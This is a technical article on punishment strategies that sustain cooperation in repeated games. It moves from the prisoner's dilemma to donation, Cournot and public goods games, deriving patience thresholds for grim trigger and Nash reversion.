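# Punishment strategies for cooperation in repeated games with more than two actions

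## Punishment strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each sees what the others did in earlier rounds. A player can therefore use a punishment strategy, which means cooperating as long as the others do and making them worse off, temporarily or permanently, if they stop. Such strategies can explain how two firms keep their prices high without a contract, or how military rivals hold down their spending. In most situations like these, players can cooperate to different degrees. For example, a firm can undercut its rival by a penny or by half the price. But the best-known punishment strategies come from the prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game in which each player has only two actions.

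### A single round

In the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual account of the game's origin, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation and studied it in repeated form from the start, having two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession in early 1950.

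Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), which surveys the laboratory experiments, lists the standard names for the four payoffs. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T. Joint cooperation gives each player the reward, R, and joint defection gives each the punishment, P. A player who cooperates against a defector gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. A common textbook version sets T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, the row player's payoff is listed first.

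| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting strictly dominates cooperating here, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, or combination of actions from which no player gains by changing their own action alone.

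Mutual defection is also a poor result. The two payoffs add up to 4 when both players cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does, so mutual cooperation is efficient, which here means that it has the largest total payoff. The ordering of the four payoffs does not guarantee this. If T were 5 and the rest stayed the same, two players who took turns defecting would each average 2.5 a round, more than the 2 they would get by always cooperating. To rule this out, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S.

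A player's minmax payoff in a single round is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player if they respond as well as possible. Row's best reply earns 3 if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects, so Row's minmax payoff is the smaller figure, 1. No threatened punishment can hold a player below their minmax payoff, because a player who anticipates the punishment can always choose the best reply to it.

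### Repetition and patience

When players repeat the game, the single round becomes the stage game, and each player cares about a whole stream of payoffs. To put a value on the stream, theorists multiply each round's payoff by a discount factor, δ, once for every round of delay. δ lies between 0 and 1. A player who gets 2 in every round, for ever, has a stream worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

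There are two ways to interpret δ. If the payoffs are money and the interest rate per round is r, then δ = 1/(1 + r), and a low δ means an impatient player. Alternatively, δ is the probability that there will be another round. The mathematics is nearly the same, but the second interpretation suits experiments because nobody can play forever in a laboratory. Experimenters end the game at random, with a probability that the subjects know. Dal Bó and Fréchette trace this method to a 1978 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan. A pair can expect to play ten rounds in total if δ = 0.9 and two if δ = 0.5.

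A strategy in the repeated game is a complete rule. It fixes an action for the opening round and another for every history that could come after it, including histories that should never arise if everybody follows the rule. Much of the literature turns on three such rules:

- Grim trigger: cooperate in the opening round, and go on cooperating as long as nobody has ever defected. After any defection, by either player, defect for ever.
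- Fixed-length punishment: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for k rounds whatever happens during them, then go back to cooperating.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate in the opening round, and after that copy what the other player did in the round before.

Grim trigger is as old as the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash, who introduced the equilibrium concept, described the strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment and noted that it is an equilibrium when the number of rounds is indefinite. Tit-for-tat became famous in the early 1980s after winning two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

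### The patience that grim trigger needs

Suppose both players use grim trigger, and nobody has defected yet. Row is wondering whether to defect now. Going on cooperating earns 2 in every round, a stream worth 2/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 3 at once. From the next round on Column defects for ever, and Row can do no better than defect too, for 1 a round. The stream from defecting is therefore worth

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

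Row has no reason to defect if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and so δ ≥ 1/2.

A more intuitive way to get the same answer is to set the gain against the loss. Defecting brings 1 extra today and costs 1 in every later round, and a loss of 1 in every later round is worth δ/(1 − δ) now. At δ = 0.4 that comes to about 0.67, too little to deter anyone. At δ = 0.5 it is exactly 1, and at δ = 0.9 it is 9. With letters in place of the numbers, the same steps give

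δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A bigger temptation calls for more patience, and so does a milder punishment. The sucker's payoff drops out altogether, because a player who is sure that the other will use grim trigger never expects to receive it. (The same comparison, adapted to other stage games, lies behind Friedman's theorem on returning to a Nash equilibrium after a deviation.)

A shorter punishment sustains cooperation only if the players are more patient. If they defect for only k rounds, the condition becomes δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1. One round of punishment is never enough, since δ is below 1. The lecture handout *Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a minimum δ of about 0.618 for two rounds and 0.544 for three. As k grows, the minimum falls towards 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger.

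Tit-for-tat also punishes a single defection for one round, but it deters defection whenever δ ≥ 1/2 because its punishment ends differently. Under a one-round fixed punishment, both players defect for a round and the offender gets 1. Under tit-for-tat, the offender can restore cooperation only by cooperating while the other player defects, and gets 0 in that round. The offender therefore gets 3 and then 0, instead of 2 and 2 from steady cooperation, so defecting brings no gain if 2 + 2δ ≥ 3. The threshold is the same if the offender defects for several rounds before cooperating again, or never cooperates again.

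### Threats that a player would carry out

The calculation so far covers only whether players would start to defect, not whether they would carry out the punishment. A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game does not require that they would, because it requires each strategy to be optimal only along the path that play actually takes. Subgame perfection is a stronger requirement. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player gains by departing from them after any history, including one in which someone has defected and a punishment is under way.

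There are infinitely many histories and, after each, infinitely many ways to depart from the strategy. The one-shot deviation principle reduces the checking needed. It is enough to check that no player can gain by changing one action, once, and then returning to the strategy. *Repeated Games*, a lecture summary from the London School of Economics, gives the reasoning. If a plan of departures beats the strategy, we can take the last round in which the plan departs and restore the original action there. If this lowers the player's payoff, that one departure was profitable by itself. If it doesn't, the plan is just as good without that departure, and we can repeat the step with the last one that remains. Eventually we reach a single profitable departure.

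A plan with infinitely many departures has no last one, but discounting lets the player replace it with a finite plan. Payoffs far enough in the future weigh so little today that the player can cut the plan off at some distant round and keep at least half of the gain. Without discounting, the principle can fail. The same notes give the example of a lone player who earns 1 for choosing *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* is a bad strategy, but no single switch to *a* improves on it.

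Grim trigger passes the test when δ ≥ 1/2. If nobody has defected, the calculation above shows that neither player gains by defecting. If somebody has, the other player will defect for ever regardless, so cooperating for one round would earn 0 instead of 1 and change nothing afterwards. The punishment must be triggered by either player's defection, including one's own. Suppose instead that each player reacted only to the other's defections, and that Row has just defected against a cooperating Column. Column now defects for ever, but Row has seen only cooperation from Column and so is supposed to cooperate in the next round, earning 0 when defecting would earn 1. That version is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. Fixed-length punishment must also be triggered by either player's defection, and it then passes the test when δ is above its own threshold.

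Tit-for-tat fares much worse. Suppose again that Row has defected once against a cooperating Column. Under tit-for-tat, Column now defects while Row cooperates, then they swap moves, and so on without end. Column's payoffs are 3, 0, 3, 0, …, worth 3/(1 − δ²). If Column overlooked the offence and cooperated, both players would return to 2 a round, worth 2/(1 − δ). Punishing is at least as good as overlooking only if δ ≤ 1/2. But tit-for-tat deters the first defection only if δ ≥ 1/2, so in this matrix it is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2, as shown in the handout by checking all four combinations of last-round moves. Since 2R > T + S, the same inequality that makes cooperation efficient, alternating defections yield less on average than cooperation, so a patient victim would rather overlook the offence.

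Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because both players defecting in every round, whatever has happened, is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every value of δ.

### A known last round

All of these strategies depend on the threat of punishment in later rounds. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Nothing they do in round 100 can be punished later, so they treat it as a one-shot game and both defect. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, shows that defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

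The argument holds for any stage game with a single Nash equilibrium, even without dominant strategies, because the players then have only one credible way to play the last round. It fails if there are two equilibria and one is better for both players, because they can agree to play the better one in the last round if everyone has kept to the agreement and the worse one if not. The LSE notes give a two-round example in which a player who breaks the agreement gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the second, so the threat works for any δ of at least 1/3.

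The players do not need to know the exact number of rounds either. It is enough that an upper bound is common knowledge, because if play reached the bound, that round would be the last, and the unravelling could start from there. Even a shopkeeper and a customer can put some bound on the number of sales they will ever make, so the argument seems to rule out cooperation almost everywhere. But according to the encyclopedia, the argument assumes far more than the bound. Each player has to believe that the other will go on reasoning in this way, even after a long run of cooperation that, by the same reasoning, should never have happened. Slightly relaxing this assumption changes the result. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. The problem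 does not arise when the game has a constant probability of continuing, because the players never know that a round is the last.

### What having only two actions makes easy

These strategies are short to describe because the prisoner's dilemma has only one way to defect. A trigger therefore needs no threshold, the best deviation always earns T, and "copy the other player" has a single obvious meaning.

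Defecting is dominant, so a player who thinks only of the present round will defect whether the other player is cooperating or punishing. The designer of a strategy therefore always knows which deviation to check. Punishing also requires no sacrifice in the round itself, because defecting is what the punisher would do if the game were played only once.

Mutual defection is the worst punishment either player can impose, because it gives each player 1, which is also the minmax payoff. Debraj Ray (2006) concludes in *Repeated Games* that the players can sustain any subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome by threatening to return to mutual defection. Below δ = 1/2, no strategy can keep both players of this matrix cooperating in every round, since a player who defects gets 3 immediately and can then secure at least 1 per round by continuing to defect.

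Each of these can fail when players have more than two actions. A player who has agreed to contribute ten units can contribute nine, and the other has to decide whether that counts as a defection and how much punishment it deserves. Defecting can stop being dominant even when mutual defection remains the only Nash equilibrium, as the encyclopedia shows by adding a third move to the matrix. Players may also be able to threaten each other with something worse than mutual defection. In one of Ray's examples, where two firms choose between low, medium and high output, the Nash equilibrium pays each firm 7, but either firm can hold the other to 0.

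## Checking whether the game has the right structure

Before choosing a punishment strategy for a game with many actions, a designer should work out four payoffs from the stage game. If the game is symmetric, meaning that all players have the same choices and payoffs, one set of figures covers everybody:

- e is each player's payoff under full cooperation, the combination of actions with the largest total payoff.
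- n is each player's payoff under full defection, the Nash equilibrium of the stage game.
- d is the payoff from the best deviation, the most profitable one-round departure from full cooperation while the others keep to it.
- m is each player's minmax payoff, the floor for any punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma these are R, P, T and P again. Returning to full defection can support cooperation only if d > e > n. If d were no higher than e, nobody would gain by deviating, and if n were as high as e, full defection would leave nobody worse off. It is easy to miss that a large game fails this test. One of Ray's three-action examples has a single Nash equilibrium, which gives each player 4, and no other cell has a larger total, so the players need no threats to reach the highest total.

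### Three examples

In a donation game, a player can pay a cost to give the other player a benefit. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, treat the version with two actions as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma: cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, where b > c > 0, and defecting does neither. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, add an action in between, called moderation. In the version used here, cooperating costs 1 and gives 3, and moderation costs 0.5 and gives 2. The row player's payoffs are:

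| | Other cooperates | Other moderates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Defect | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Defecting is the best action in every column, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. The worst the other player can do is defect, which leaves a defector with 0.

A Cournot duopoly has a continuous range of actions. Two firms simultaneously choose outputs q₁ and q₂, each between 0 and 1. The price is 1 − q₁ − q₂ and production costs nothing, so firm 1 earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). If Q is total output, total profit is Q(1 − Q), which is largest at Q = 1/2. If the firms split this output equally, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8.

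A firm whose rival produces q does best by producing (1 − q)/2. In a Nash equilibrium, both firms do this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #8* shows that the only such equilibrium is for each firm to produce 1/3, which gives each a payoff of 1/9. If its rival keeps to 1/4, a firm's best reply is to produce 3/8, which lowers the price to 3/8 and earns the firm 9/64. The minmax payoff is 0, because a firm can always secure 0 by producing nothing, and a rival that produces 1 can hold it to that.

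The last example is a public goods game, the standard model of a group in which everyone benefits from each member's contribution. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* illustrates it with farmers who decide whether to help pay for irrigation. In the version used here, four players have 10 units each and choose how many to contribute. Each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player, including the contributor, who therefore loses 0.5 while the group receives 2 in total. The dilemma exists only if the return per player lies between 1/4 and 1. Below 1/4 the group would lose by contributing, and above 1 each player would contribute without any threat of punishment.

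If all four contribute everything, each receives half of 40, which is 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 10 plus half of 30, or 25. The worst the other three can do to a player is contribute nothing, which leaves that player with 10.

| | Donation game | Cournot duopoly | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | both cooperate | 1/4 each | 10 each |
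| e | 2 | 1/8 (0.125) | 20 |
| Full defection | both defect | 1/3 each | 0 each |
| n | 0 | 1/9 (0.111) | 10 |
| Best deviation | defect | 3/8 | 0 |
| d | 3 | 9/64 (0.141) | 25 |
| m | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Full defection dominant? | yes | no | yes |
| Additive? | yes | no | yes |
| Average payoff from taking turns | 1 | 1/8 | 17.5 |

### Finding the efficient outcome

Full cooperation doesn't always mean everyone choosing the most generous action. It does in the public goods game, but *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) gives a donation game in which it doesn't. Each player chooses a level s between 0 and 2, at a cost of 2s, and the other player receives 5(1 − e^(−2s)), where e here is the base of natural logarithms. The benefit levels off while the cost keeps rising. The best common level is ½ log 5, about 0.8, where each player gets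 about 2.39. If both donated the maximum, each would get only about 0.91, so a strategy that treated anything below 2 as a defection would enforce a bad outcome.

The efficient outcome in the three-level donation game also depends on the exact payoffs. Cooperating adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the total payoff and moderation adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so mutual cooperation is efficient. Lesigang and colleagues vary the benefit of cooperating from 2.2 to 4 in their simulations. At 2.2, cooperating adds only 1.2, so mutual moderation is efficient instead.

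The players may also do better by taking turns than by all choosing the same action, as in a prisoner's dilemma where T + S > 2R. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues conjecture in *How individuals learn to take turns* that people tend to learn to alternate in such games.

In the donation game, players who take turns defecting get an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 per round, half the payoff from steady cooperation. If the public goods players take turns contributing nothing, each gets 25 in one round out of four and 15 in the other three, an average of 17.5.

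The Cournot duopoly is a borderline case. If one firm produces 1/2 and the other stays out, the active firm earns 1/4. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* shows that total profit can never exceed 1/4, so firms that alternate as monopolist average 1/8 each, exactly what they would earn by sharing the market. But discounting favours the firm that goes first. At δ = 0.9, its profits are worth the same as a constant 0.132 a round, and the other firm's are worth 0.118.

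Other considerations can break the tie. Amelio and Biancini (2010), in *Alternating Monopoly and Tacit Collusion*, find that firms may prefer to alternate when information is incomplete, because a firm can see whether its rival has entered the market before prices are set, which makes monitoring cheaper. Firms that alternate can still use a trigger strategy, where a deviation means acting out of turn. Corchón, Correa-Lopera and Moreno (2026), in *Collusion when players take turns*, model two players who take turns to win a contract or an office while the other submits a ludicrous proposal or none. Grim trigger can sustain the arrangement, in some cases over two ranges of δ with a gap between them.

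### Finding the best deviation

In the donation and public goods games, the best deviation is to defect fully. In the Cournot duopoly, where the agreed quantity is 1/4 and the Nash quantity is 1/3, the best deviation is to produce 3/8. A firm that did so would gain 1/64 over the agreed profit, whereas a firm that deviated to 1/3 would earn 5/36 and gain only 1/72. A designer who checked only the Nash quantity would therefore underestimate the temptation by a ninth and might trust a punishment that is slightly too weak.

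When firms compete on price, the most profitable deviations can be very close to the agreed action. In the Bertrand model, as Ray sets it out, the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market, so a firm that shares the market at a high price gains most by undercutting its rivals by as little as possible. No deviation is strictly the best, because a smaller cut is always slightly better, so the designer has to use the limit, which is the whole market's profit at the agreed price. If the agreed price is above the monopoly price, the best deviation is to drop to the monopoly price.

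The best deviation also depends on what the others are doing, unless full defection is dominant, as it is in the donation and public goods games. In the Cournot duopoly, producing 1/3 is a best reply only to 1/3. If the rival punishes by producing 1/2, the best reply falls to 1/4, so a firm that was tempted to produce too much under the agreement is now tempted to produce less. In Ray's example with low, medium and high output, medium is the Nash action, but against high output it earns −4, while low output earns 0. In such games, the strategy's designer has to find the best deviation separately for each phase.

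### Checking whether the game is additive

A game is additive if each player's payoff is the sum of one part set by their own action and one part set by the other's. The donation game is additive because a player pays the cost of their own action and receives the benefit of the other's. We can test any two-player game for additivity by checking whether the gain from switching between two actions is the same whatever the other player does. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting in the donation game always gains 1. A Cournot firm that switches from producing 1/4 to 3/8 gains 1/64 if its rival produces 1/4, gains nothing if its rival produces 3/8, and loses 1/64 if its rival produces 1/2.

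The public goods game passes the same test with more players. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) shows that in the linear version, where every contribution brings the same return, the gain from contributing does not depend on how many others contribute. In the example, it is always −0.5 per unit. According to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024), one round of the linear game is equivalent to each player playing a separate donation game with every other member of the group. For each unit contributed, the contributor loses a net 0.5, or 1/6 per partner, and each of the three partners gains 0.5. The equivalence covers only the payoffs, not the options for punishing. In three separate games, a player could withhold from one offender and keep giving to the other two, but a player who stops contributing to a common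 pool hurts all three.

Additivity makes a strategy much easier to check. Lesigang and colleagues explain that payoffs in a repeated additive game depend only on how often each player chooses each action, not on which actions they play in the same round. Suppose a player uses a reactive strategy, one that depends only on what the opponent did in the previous round. If the players do not discount the future, the opponent can do no better than play one action in every round. With three actions, three comparisons are enough to check whether the strategy is a Nash equilibrium against itself.

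Additivity also means that, in a symmetric game, taking turns with different actions cannot give a higher total payoff than both players always choosing the action that adds most to the total. This is because each player's action adds its own amount, whatever the other player does.

### Checking whether anything is harsher than full defection

If n = m, full defection is already the harshest punishment the players can inflict. If m is lower than n, a harsher one may be possible.

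With more than two players, m can be hard to compute. *Approximability and parameterized complexity of minmax values* (2008) proves that even approximating it closely is NP-hard for three-player games, so probably no method is fast for every large game. In simple games, a shortcut is to look for an action that guarantees a player some payoff whatever the others do, and then for actions by which the others can hold the player to exactly that payoff. If both exist, that payoff is m, and the others could not push it lower even by randomising.

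A player who defects in the donation game gets at least 0, and a player who contributes nothing in the public goods game keeps at least 10. Players get exactly these payoffs when everyone defects fully, so neither game has a harsher punishment. A Cournot firm can guarantee itself only 0, and firms can lower profits below the Nash level of 1/9 by each producing more than 1/3. If both produce 3/8, each earns 3/32, about 0.094. If both produce 1/2, the price is zero and neither earns anything. Such a punishment also hurts the firm that carries it out, which could earn 1/16 by producing 1/4 against a rival's 1/2, so the strategy has to give it a reason to punish.

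An additive game can have harsher actions too. Lesigang and colleagues point out that their middle action becomes a costly punishment if its benefit is negative. If we replace moderation with an action that costs 0.5 and takes 2 from the other player, mutual defection still gives each player 0 and remains the only Nash equilibrium, but the minmax payoff falls to −2.

### More than one Nash equilibrium

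Each of the three examples has a single Nash equilibrium, so backward induction rules out cooperation if the players know which round is the last. A second equilibrium can change this. The two-round agreement described in the previous section uses a variant of the prisoner's dilemma from Ray's notes, with three actions, C, D and E:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| D | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
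| E | 6, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual C gives the largest total payoff, but each player would rather switch to E and get 6. Mutual D and mutual E are both Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses D with probability 1/4 and E otherwise, and gets an expected payoff of 1, the same as in mutual E. "Full defection" is therefore ambiguous until the designer chooses an equilibrium. Mutual E is the natural choice for a punishment because it holds each player to the minmax payoff of 1.

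Under the two-round agreement, both players play C in the first round. In the second, they play D if both played C and E otherwise. Playing C is worth 5 + 4δ and deviating to E is worth 6 + δ, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 1/3. The same δ is enough for a longer game, because a player who deviates earlier loses more rounds of cooperation. Over 100 rounds, two players could play C 99 times and then D once. The plan's weakness is that after a deviation, both players would prefer to ignore it and play D instead of E.

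Benoit and Krishna (1985) generalised this idea in *Finitely Repeated Games*. They proved that, under weak conditions, players can achieve average payoffs close to any feasible combination that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff, if the game is long enough. One condition is that every player has at least two different Nash payoffs, so that the others can threaten to end the game on the worse one.

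Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that it can be enough for one player to have two different one-round Nash payoffs. In Smith's three-player example, players 1 and 2 get 2 in every Nash equilibrium, but player 3 gets 2 in some and 3 in others. The threat of ending the game with an equilibrium that gives player 3 only 2 can make player 3 choose an otherwise unattractive action for some rounds before the end. During those rounds, the other two are in effect playing a different game, whose equilibrium gives player 2 only 1. This makes it possible to threaten player 2, whose cooperation then makes it possible to threaten player 1. Without discounting, player 2 can have more than one equilibrium payoff only if the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only if it lasts at least 19. If no such chain of threats reaches a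 player, that player gets their one-round Nash payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game. Demeze-Jouatsa later gave a counterexample to a step in this literature, but confirmed Smith's characterisation with a different proof.

The equilibria must differ in their payoffs, however many there are. With three or more firms, Ray's Bertrand game has several Nash equilibria, but every firm earns zero in all of them, so switching from one to another can't punish any firm.

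A small change to a model can also add an equilibrium with different payoffs. The Cournot example lets the price go negative, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on cartels, stops it at zero. With that floor and no costs, both firms producing 1 becomes a second Nash equilibrium, since a firm whose rival produces 1 earns nothing at any output. Two firms that met only twice could then produce 1/4 each in the first round, under the threat that if either deviated, they would produce 1 each in the second round instead of 1/3 each. A deviation would gain 1/64 in the first round and lose 1/9 in the second, so the threat would work for any δ of at least 9/64. The threat is fragile, though, because a firm loses nothing by producing less than 1, and earns something if its rival does the same.

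## Returning to full defection after any deviation

The simplest way to extend grim trigger to a game with many actions is to treat all deviations alike. The players agree on an action for each of them, ideally full cooperation, and count anything else as a defection. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 9.9 units instead of 10 is treated the same as one who contributes nothing. After any deviation by any player, all players switch permanently to the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, a punishment economists call Nash reversion.

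### Friedman's theorem

The standard result about Nash reversion comes from *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971), which applies mainly to oligopoly and uses "supergame" to mean an infinite sequence of ordinary games. *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016) gives a short modern statement. For any Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and any feasible payoffs that give every player more than that equilibrium does, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs if δ is high enough. Feasible payoffs include averages over different outcomes, which players can reach by letting a public lottery pick the outcome in each round.

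The theorem places no limit on the number of players or actions, and it allows for discounting. Fudenberg and Maskin, who extended the theorem to harsher punishments in 1986, describe Friedman as an early exception in a literature mostly about players who do not discount the future.

Friedman also wanted to predict which of the many possible agreements firms would reach. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* argues that the usual notions of a threat make no sense in these games, and replaces them with "temptation", which compares a player's one-round gain from deviating with what the player loses afterwards. It proposes as the solution an efficient outcome at which all players face the same temptation. Proposition 3 states that such an outcome always exists, but its proof is wrong.

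In a one-page note two years later, Friedman (1973) explained the error. The proof assumed that each efficient combination of payoffs fixes the players' temptations. But several combinations of actions can produce the same payoffs and give the players different temptations, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the proof used, does not apply. Kakutani's more general theorem allows several values, but only if they form a convex set, and here they may not. Friedman repaired the proposition by strengthening the assumptions. His preferred repair works, for example, if only one combination of actions leads to each efficient combination of payoffs.

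The error does not affect the theorem on Nash reversion, which needs no fixed-point argument beyond the one for the existence of a Nash equilibrium. It also does not affect the three examples, because players with the same payoffs who choose the same action always face the same temptation to deviate.

### How patient the players must be

The players make the same comparison as under grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, between e in every round and d once followed by n for ever. They have no reason to deviate if e ≥ (1 − δ)d + δn, which rearranges to

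δ ≥ (d − e)/(d − n).

Intermediate actions affect this threshold only if one of them is the most profitable deviation. Every deviation leads to the same punishment, so if the most profitable one isn't worth it, none of the others is.

The threshold equals the gain from deviating, d − e, divided by the sum of that gain and e − n, the loss in each later round.

| | Donation game | Cournot duopoly | Public goods game |
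|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the best deviation, d − e | 1 | 1/64 | 5 |
| Loss in each later round, e − n | 2 | 1/72 | 10 |
| Lowest δ for full cooperation | 1/3 | 9/17 (0.529) | 1/3 |

The Cournot firms need the most patience. They gain little by deviating, but they also lose little when punished, because each earns 1/9 in the Nash equilibrium, compared with 1/8 under the agreement. Problem Set #9 from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the same threshold. If a designer mistook the Nash quantity, 1/3, for the best deviation, the formula would give a threshold of 1/2. The agreement would then look safe at δ = 0.51, but each firm would gain by producing 3/8.

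The threat is credible with any number of actions, for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma. Once the punishment has started, a player's actions don't affect later rounds, and no action, including an intermediate one, earns the player more in the current round than their own Nash action when the others play theirs. The condition above is therefore the only one to check.

The effect of adding players depends on the game. The chapter on cartels from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that the threshold for a Cournot cartel rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows. For N firms without costs, the condition works out as

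δ ≥ (N + 1)²/((N + 1)² + 4N),

which is 0.57 for three firms, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. A hundred firms that share the monopoly profit get 0.0025 each, and one that deviates gets about 0.064.

In the public goods game, the threshold for N players is (1 − α)/((N − 1)α), where α is the return to each player from one contributed unit. If α stays at 0.5 while the group grows from four players to ten, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/9, because a player who deviates loses the contributions of more people. If the group's total return per unit stays at 2 instead, α falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises from 1/3 to 4/9.

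### Agreements that change from round to round

The agreed actions can vary from round to round. *Infinitely Repeated Games*, lecture slides from Osaka City University, gives the general condition. The rest of the agreed path must, in every round, be worth at least as much to each player as their best one-round payoff followed by the Nash payoff forever.

Applied to the Cournot firms that take turns as monopolist, this condition gives a surprising result. The firm whose turn it is to stay out seems to be the one to worry about, since it could produce 1/4 and earn 1/16. It will stay out if δ is at least 0.56. But the active firm has a way out as well. If it produces slightly more than 1/2, it loses almost nothing in the current round and starts the punishment. The Nash equilibrium then gives it 1/9 in the next round, when it would otherwise have had to stay out and earn nothing. To prevent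 this, the agreement must be worth more from the next round on than the punishment:

δ/(4(1 − δ²)) ≥ 1/(9(1 − δ)),

which holds if δ ≥ 0.8. Taking turns earns the firms the same average profit as sharing the market equally, but under Nash reversion it takes much more patience.

### Lowering the target

Players who are too impatient to sustain full cooperation may still be able to sustain partial cooperation. They can agree on any outcome that gives everyone more than n. The condition stays the same, except that e is now the payoff from keeping to that outcome and d is the payoff from the best deviation from it.

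In the donation game, two players who always moderate get 1.5 each. A player who defects against a moderator gets 2, so the threshold for δ is (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 0) = 0.25. Players with a δ of 0.3 can therefore sustain moderation but not full cooperation, and they get three quarters of the full-cooperation payoff.

Players need less patience to sustain moderation than cooperation because moderation gives more benefit per unit of cost. If both players choose an action that costs c and gives the other player b, then e = b − c, d = b and n = 0, and the threshold is c/b. Cooperation gives 3 for a cost of 1, so its threshold is 1/3, while moderation gives 2 for a cost of 0.5, so its threshold is 1/4. If cooperation gave 4, the highest benefit that Lesigang and colleagues simulate, its threshold would also be 1/4, and players would gain nothing by settling for moderation.

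Below δ = 0.25, the players can sustain nothing except defection, not even an agreement to take turns. Let K be the two players' highest combined cost in any round of an agreement. By defecting in that round, each player would save their own share of K, and no punishment could push their later payoff below 0. The later rounds must therefore be worth at least K to the two players together. No action gives more than 4 per unit of cost, so their combined net payoff in any round is at most 3K. All the later rounds are then worth at most 3Kδ/(1 − δ), which is less than K if δ is below 0.25.

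Taking turns helps in a narrow range of δ just below 1/3. Suppose one player cooperates while the other moderates, and they swap roles every round. The cooperator gets 1 and the moderator gets 2.5, for an average of 1.75. The cooperator has the stronger temptation, and keeps to the agreement if (2.5δ + δ²)/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least about 0.319.

Agreeing to contribute less does not make cooperation easier to sustain in the public goods game. If everyone agrees to contribute x units, a player who keeps all x gains 0.5x in that round and loses x in every later round. Both amounts are proportional to x, so the threshold is 1/3 for any x.

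Aiming for a lower level of cooperation reduces the δ required if the first units contributed bring more benefit than later ones. In McAvoy and Hauert's donation game with a continuous range of levels, the best common level is about 0.8, and sustaining it takes a δ of about 0.40. If the players aim for 0.4 instead, a δ of 0.29 is enough, and each gets 1.95 rather than 2.39.

### The lowest sustainable quantity in Cournot

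The Cournot firms can adjust their target continuously. If both produce q, each earns q(1 − 2q). The best reply to q is (1 − q)/2, which earns (1 − q)²/4. Nash reversion therefore sustains q if

q(1 − 2q) ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − q)²/4 + δ/9.

Multiplying by 36 and collecting terms gives

(81 − 9δ)q² − (54 − 18δ)q + (9 − 5δ) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is zero at q = 1/3, because firms that already produce the Nash quantity have no reason to deviate. The product of the two roots is (9 − 5δ)/(81 − 9δ), so the other root is

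q = (9 − 5δ)/(27 − 3δ).

Every quantity between the two roots is sustainable. The lower root is the most profitable of them when δ is at most 9/17, because it is then at least 1/4. More patient firms produce 1/4.

| δ | Lowest sustainable quantity per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
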